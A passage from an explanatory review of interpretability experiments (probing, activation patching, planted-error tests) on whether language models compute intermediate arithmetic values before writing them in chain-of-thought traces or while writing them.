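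|---|---|
| Free to adapt | 21.1% |
| Recorded on edited traces | 14.7% |
| Recorded on unedited traces | 73.3% |

The control is needed because forcing any foreign attention pattern on a model might confuse it. Only the patterns from unedited traces made the model follow the changed number much more often, which is good evidence that it normally shifts its attention away from a number that doesn't fit.

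A second experiment replaced the hidden state at the 511 with one from a trace in which 611 was the correct value. The model mostly continued from 611 when the replacement was made in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when it was made earlier or later. Late replacements may fail because information about the old value has already reached later positions. The failure of early replacements fits the idea that the first layers mark a number as doubtful. When Kang and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with doubt from the hidden states, the model followed the changed number 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, but they consider this test inconclusive.

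The researchers chose this step for the main experiments, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. At the step where the model first repeats the finished sum, even imposing attention patterns from unedited traces made it follow the edit less often than when its attention was free. The task was also easy enough that the model could probably solve it without a trace.

If the argument is right, silent recovery shows that a model can do without a written number, but not that it does so in ordinary traces. Planted-error tests would then underestimate copying. Propagation is stronger evidence of copying, because the model followed the number despite the conflict. Experiments on hidden states, however, can overestimate it. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a model's internal state activated a pathway it didn't normally use, so the 73.3% may be too high.

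A better test would combine several of these methods. The experimenter could leave the text of the apples trace unedited and record the hidden states from a second trace, "25 - 20 = 5, 5 + 6 =". While the model works on the first trace, its attention stays frozen in the unedited pattern, and the experimenter replaces the hidden states at one possible source with those from the second trace. Each source predicts a different set of answers:

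| Hidden states replaced | Model copies the written 3 | Model uses the "=" sign | Model subtracts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every written 3 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| The "=" sign after "23 - 20" | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Every 23 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The experimenter should start the replacements at the written 3 in the first layer, where the state contains only the token itself. In higher layers it may already contain information from the "=" sign. Because one source can supply the number when another is replaced, the experimenter should also replace the sources in pairs and all together. Three sources give only eight combinations, so the experimenter can compute exact Shapley values, preferably from the probability of 9 or 11 rather than only the model's final choice.

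Running every combination again with attention free to adapt would measure the effect that Kang and colleagues describe. If the answers stay the same, the intervention hasn't redirected the model's attention in a way that affects them. If the model follows the written value only when its attention is frozen, ordinary planted-error tests are missing some of the copying. Replacing states with those from a differently worded trace with the same numbers would show how much the replacement itself disrupts the model. The model's own mistakes provide a final check, because nobody has edited those traces. If the model normally copies, the value it writes after a mistake should usually be consistent with the wrong number.

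## Is an intermediate value worked out before it is written or while it is written?

When a model writes "23 - 20 = 3", the text doesn't show when the model did the subtraction. The model may have done it on reaching the "=" sign, or earlier, while reading the question, in which case it only wrote down a number it already had.

The timing matters for copying because editing the trace doesn't change the question's hidden states. If those states already hold a 3, the model can still use it when the written 3 is replaced with a 5, without subtracting again. If they hold only the 23 and the 20, the written 3 may be the main record of the result.

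### Reading B in the question and in the trace

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, studied this with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The intermediate value B is 5 and the answer is 6. After three worked examples, the model writes this trace:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The problems come in five levels of difficulty:

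| Level | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | One calculation |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | Two calculations, in reading order |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | Two calculations, in reverse order |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | The same, plus an equation the answer doesn't need |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | Three calculations, in reverse order |

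All values are single digits, and eight of the nine models solved at least 98% of the problems at every level.

To find out when a model has a value, Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer. Each probe learns a list of weights w_c for each digit c from 0 to 9. Given a hidden state h, it predicts the digit for which w_c · h is largest. They count a value as available from the first position where the best probe is right more than 90% of the time.

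In Qwen2.5-7B on level 3, the best probe in the question read B correctly 50.5% of the time and the answer 17.9% of the time. During the trace, both figures rose to 100%. B became easy to read in the step "B = 5" and A in the step "A = 6", at about the point where the model wrote each value. Across the nine models, probes read B correctly 29% to 67% of the time before the trace and at least 95% of the time during it.

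The 17.9% is probably not meaningful, because five of the models had exactly 17.8%, which is presumably what a probe scores by always predicting the most common answer. The 50.5% falls well short of the threshold, but the question's states evidently contain some information about B.

The paper's first version, from 2024, reported a very different figure for the same model and level. Probes read B before the trace 99.7% of the time, and the paper concluded that models solve simple steps in advance. The version published in 2026 concludes that models compute the values while writing. A result that changes this much between versions must depend heavily on details of the setup, which is a reason not to rely on probes alone.

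### Changing B from inside

Activation patching can show whether the model uses a state. If replacing a state with the matching one from a problem with "B = 2 + 4" changes the answer from 6 to 7, that state influenced the answer.

In the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues changed the model's answer by patching the latest relevant equation in the trace. Patching the question had hardly any effect.

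Kudo and colleagues also looked at the moment when the model writes the 5 in "A = 1 + 5". The model could take the 5 from the step "B = 5" or add 2 and 3 again. If it were adding again, patches to the earlier step "B = 2 + 3" should matter. Only patches to "B = 5" had a strong effect, so they conclude that the model relies on the written result and doesn't recompute it.

This is good evidence of copying, because the model followed the changed value even though the 2 and the 3 were intact. It is less clear whether the model reads the written 5 or the state at the "=" sign, because the step "B = 5" includes both, and an effect of the whole step doesn't show which one matters.

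An experiment in the 2024 version tested which value the model uses when the question and the trace disagree. The researchers patched the states in the question that seemed to hold B with states from a problem with "B = 2 + 4", then made the model continue from the original trace with "B = 2 + 3". The answer agreed with the trace every time, although the same patch had always changed the answer when the model wrote its own trace. This suggests that a written value overrides one held in the question's states. But patches in the question had so little effect in the later version that we can't be sure those states held a finished B at all.

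### What a probe can mistake for a result

Shalev Merin re-tested these findings in a preprint dated November 2026. The main objection is that a probe can predict B even if the model hasn't calculated it. The question contains the 2 and the 3, and the model's later states contain traces of both. A probe adds up evidence from the whole state, so it can learn that a large first or second digit makes a large sum more likely. It may then predict B from the inputs fairly often by doing much of the addition itself.

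To show how widely such traces spread, Shalev Merin took school word problems and made ten versions of each that differed only in one digit. The hidden states at the last token of the prompt differ between these versions only because of that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes everything the versions have in common:

difference = state of one version − average state of all ten versions

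Probes trained on these differences identified the digit correctly 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more than 90% of the time in a fourth. Ordinary probes, which see one prompt at a time, were right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even after training on 45,000 questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52%. The state contained the digit, but the digit's effect on it was small compared with the differences between questions.

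The same method can also detect irrelevant words. When the prompt mentioned that a nearby park had 43 red benches, the method could identify the color almost perfectly in one model. So we can't conclude that a model computed a value just because a probe finds it, or that the value is absent because a probe fails.

The 90% threshold has the same weakness. In the re-test of the A and B problems, an ordinary probe at the end of the question read the first operand of B's equation only 59% of the time. The threshold would therefore count that operand as missing from the model, even though the question states it.

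### Is it more than the inputs?

Shalev Merin therefore compares each probe on the hidden states with one given only the input digits. The second probe can get anything from the digits that the first could get from separate traces of the 2 and the 3. If the first probe does better, the model must have combined the digits in some way.

In Qwen2.5-7B it did do better, by 12 to 38 percentage points. But a state can combine two digits without representing their sum. If it contains a general mixture of the digits, a probe may be able to extract both 2 + 3 and 2 − 3 from it, although the problem needs only one of them.

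The next test uses pairs of problems that differ only in the sign. After removing what the input digits explain, Shalev Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the states the sum explains, and how much the difference explains:

D₊ = share for the sum − share for the difference, in problems with a plus

D₋ = share for the difference − share for the sum, in problems with a minus

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

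If the model holds the result it needs, D₊ and D₋ should both be clearly positive. If its states simply favor differences, D₊ is negative and D₋ is positive by the same amount, so they cancel in I.

Before the trace, the difference stood out in both kinds of problem. A small part also followed the sign, but it was too small to count as a computed value under rules Shalev Merin had set in advance. This doesn't show that B is absent, because in a control experiment the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote B, when it was certainly about to need the value.

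### Replacing the digit or replacing the sum

A third test asks whether the model uses the value. Shalev Merin first averages the hidden states of problems with the same B. The differences between these averages define a set of directions that stand for B. The experimenter then changes a state h only along these directions, using the state h* from a problem with a different B:

h′ = h + P(h* − h)

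Here P picks out the chosen directions and leaves the rest of the state alone. But B's directions overlap with those of the input digits. A problem with a different B also has a different operand, so a patch meant to change the sum may also carry over the new operand, from which the model can work out a new sum. Shalev Merin therefore removes the input digits' directions from P and checks what is left.

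The table shows results for a short trace, "B = 5, A = 6", which doesn't repeat B's equation. The patch goes on the 3, the last token of "B = 2 + 3" in the question.

| What the experimenter replaces | Model writes the other problem's B |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 96% |
| Only the directions for the digit | 96% |
| The directions for B | 30% |
| The directions for B, without those for the digit | 2% |

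The model takes the 3 from this position and does the addition later. The first and third rows alone would also be consistent with the model having already calculated B and stored it there, but the other rows show that nearly all of the effect comes from the copied digit.

Two controls show that the method can find a value when there is one. One token before the model writes B, replacing B's directions without the digit's makes the model write the other B in 61% of pairs. At the written digit of B, the replacement changes A in 81% of pairs, as copying predicts. Shalev Merin points out that both results are close to guaranteed, because the first position is right before B and the second is B itself.

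### The verdict without a trace

The case for an early B should be strongest when the model has to answer at once, because it can't write B down. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 69% of these problems correctly. Shalev Merin used only problems it got right, and chose pairs with the same answer but a different B, such as these:

| | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

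If the model stores B somewhere after reading its equation, moving the stored 4 into the first problem should produce 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem has 5 as its answer, so it would be easy to recognize when the stored value had carried over.

Five tokens lie between B's equation and the position from which the model predicts the answer. Replacing the complete hidden states at all five, in every layer, produced the telltale answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states of the digit that differed between the two equations produced it in 88% to 90%. The model evidently reads the digits again instead of carrying forward a computed value of B. Replacing a digit's state continued to have a substantial effect through layer 23 of 28, so the model combines the numbers late.

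When both problems in a pair have the same answer, here 6, the test can't show whether the model carries along a finished answer. Shalev Merin repeated the test with pairs whose answers differed, and the model then gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. Most of this effect came from the "=" sign just before the answer, so the model may prepare the answer slightly before writing it.

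The results without a trace are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about B, but they don't rule out a weak early form of the answer.

### The verdict with a trace

When the model does write a trace, Shalev Merin draws no conclusion about whether it holds B beforehand. An ordinary probe recovered B from the question 64% of the time, somewhat above the figure Kudo and colleagues reported. The operands were combined, and the test with the two signs was inconclusive.

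A small check suggests that the model would not use such a value even if it existed. In the original trace format, which repeats "B = 2 + 3" before giving the result, Shalev Merin replaced the whole state in the question from layer 12 upward. In 40 pairs, this never changed the B that the model wrote. The model apparently took the 2 and the 3 from the repeated equation. The check was outside the planned tests and covers one model at one level of difficulty.

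### A readable value that does nothing

Other experiments confirm that a model can have a value in its states without using it there. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Answering requires identifying the country, which the model never writes. From layer 12 on, a simple readout at the sentence's last token recovered the country at least 92% of the time, but replacing the state at that token in the middle layers never changed the answer.

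The model's answer depended on how the country was represented at an earlier position, the name of the city. Replacing only the country's directions at that token with another country's made the model give the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. The country was still easy to read at the end of the sentence, but the model wasn't taking it from there, so a probe can't show which of the two positions the model uses.

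Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar split in small models trained on a single task. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model has to find the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the digit is 15. The obvious method is to compute the power Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. The models answered 99.8% of new problems correctly, and probes at the token for D recovered the power and the quotient almost perfectly. The models appear to follow the formula step by step.

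Darade and Thorat then replaced everything the answer positions read from that token with information from another problem. The quotient depends on N and B, so if the answer positions got the quotient from this token, a different N or B should have changed the answer. Neither had any effect. When the other problem differed only in D, the model gave that problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The quotient was readable from the token, but the model used only D from it to produce the answer.

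Probes could read some of these values from networks with random initial weights nearly as well as from trained ones. An untrained network hasn't learned to divide N, so the probes were probably using the way it happened to mix its inputs.

### Measuring how much an answer depends on the trace

These tests all follow one value, but in *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) measure how much the answer depends on the hidden states of the whole trace. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning between the question and the answer, and on a prompt without it. At one layer, they replace the first prompt's hidden states at the trace positions with states from the second, and record how much the log-probability of a given answer falls.

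Replacing states can do damage wherever it happens. As a control, the researchers replace the same number of randomly chosen states outside the trace and average over several draws. They then calculate an index:

index = (trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

If the trace patch lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The index is 0 if the control lowers the log-probability at least as much as the trace patch does, or if both drops are tiny. Because the index is a ratio, drops of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.5, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean a large effect.

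On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index was low in all 11 models, with a maximum of 0.12. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, scored 0.08, while the larger Phi-4 scored less than 0.01 and Qwen3-4B scored 0 in every layer. The researchers describe such cases as possible "bypass", in which the answer comes from computation that doesn't go through the trace.

This is hard to interpret because the prompts supplied the reasoning in the main tests, so the models didn't write it themselves. For the yes-or-no questions, the reasoning consisted of facts and evidence from the data set. In another test, on common misconceptions, it was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the index was close to 0 for almost every question, as we would expect when there is no reasoning to depend on.

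The test on GSM8K did include worked solutions. It used DialoGPT-large, an older dialogue model. The index ranged from 0 to 0.87 over 20 problems and was 0 for five of them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on the trace when it is less confident without one. That may be true in some cases, but the problem with the second-lowest starting probability had an index of 0.

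An index of 0 also doesn't mean that the model ignored the text, as the researchers point out. Suppose a model reads the written 5 in layer 10 and copies it to the position where it will give the answer. If the experimenter replaces the states of the trace in layer 15, the index for that layer is 0 because the model has already copied the 5. A peak in one layer is therefore more informative than a low average over all layers.

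### Right answers from wrong traces

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, researchers moved information in the other direction, from a run with a reasoning trace to a run without one. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with a trace, and saved the hidden states. They then gave each model the same problem with an instruction to answer without showing any steps. Before the model began its answer, they replaced its hidden state at the last prompt token with a single hidden state from the trace.

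| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct without a trace | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all of the problems where the trace had led to a wrong answer. This does not necessarily mean that the correct values were in the model's states all along and that the model failed to write them down.

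However, the researchers tried every token of the trace in about half of the layers. For a trace of 180 tokens in Llama, that is close to 3,000 attempts per problem, and one success is enough. In wrong traces, the median share of successful patches was only 8%. Some of these successes also had little to do with the content of the state, since 21% of successful patches still led to the correct answer when the researchers replaced them with random vectors of the same length.

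More revealingly, many patches caused the model to write out new steps despite the instruction. After a patch, Llama reached the correct answer 63% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, 52% when it wrote mainly equations and 11% when it gave only an answer.

One problem asks how many days bamboo that is 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day will take to reach 600 inches. The original trace divided 600 by 30 and got 20, leaving out the height the bamboo already had. After a patch from the word "find" in that trace, the model converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted this from 600 and divided the remaining 360 by 30 to get the correct answer, 12. The patch led the model to solve the problem again, with the question still in its context, rather than supplying a stored 12.

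The location of the useful states supports this reading. Patches from verbs succeeded 42% of the time in Llama, compared with 19% for patches from the results of equations. Patches from the first quarter of the trace also succeeded more often than those from the last quarter, at 34% compared with 22%. If the useful states contained finished results, patches from written results and from near the end of the trace should have worked best. An early state can hardly contain results that the model has yet to calculate, but it may well lead the model to calculate them.

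Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. They sorted the hidden states of each trace by whether patching them in led to the correct answer, then used the averages of the two groups to build a direction for that question. Rotating one hidden state of the direct-answer prompt toward this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for an ordinary trace. The model needed about 19 tokens instead of 197.

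Because this method uses the correct answer to sort the states, it shows what a model can do when given the right direction, not what it can do unaided. A single direction averaged over all questions in a task brought no improvement. When the answer required calculation, the model still wrote short intermediate steps and continued from the values in them, even with the right direction.

### How all of this can be true at once

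The results are compatible if "the model has the value" means different things in different experiments. In the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", a probe may predict B from information about the 2 and the 3 in the model's internal state before the model has added them. The model may then add them just before writing the 5, and copy that 5 into "A = 1 + 5". If the written reasoning goes wrong, an internal state from it may still start a new attempt that ends in the right answer. None of this requires the model to have computed the 5 while reading the question.

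Qwen2.5-7B solved about 70% of these problems without writing any steps, so it can often do both additions in one round and could often work out B earlier. It seems to compute a result only when that result is needed, and when it can write a trace, B isn't needed until "B =".

A model that silently recovers from a planted error is therefore more likely to be using another written copy of the value, a new calculation from the operands or its state at the "=" sign than a result it stored while reading the question. However, the direct tests used sums of single digits in a rigid format. On a familiar problem, a model may recall the answer as soon as it has read the question, and the trace then contributes much less to the answer.
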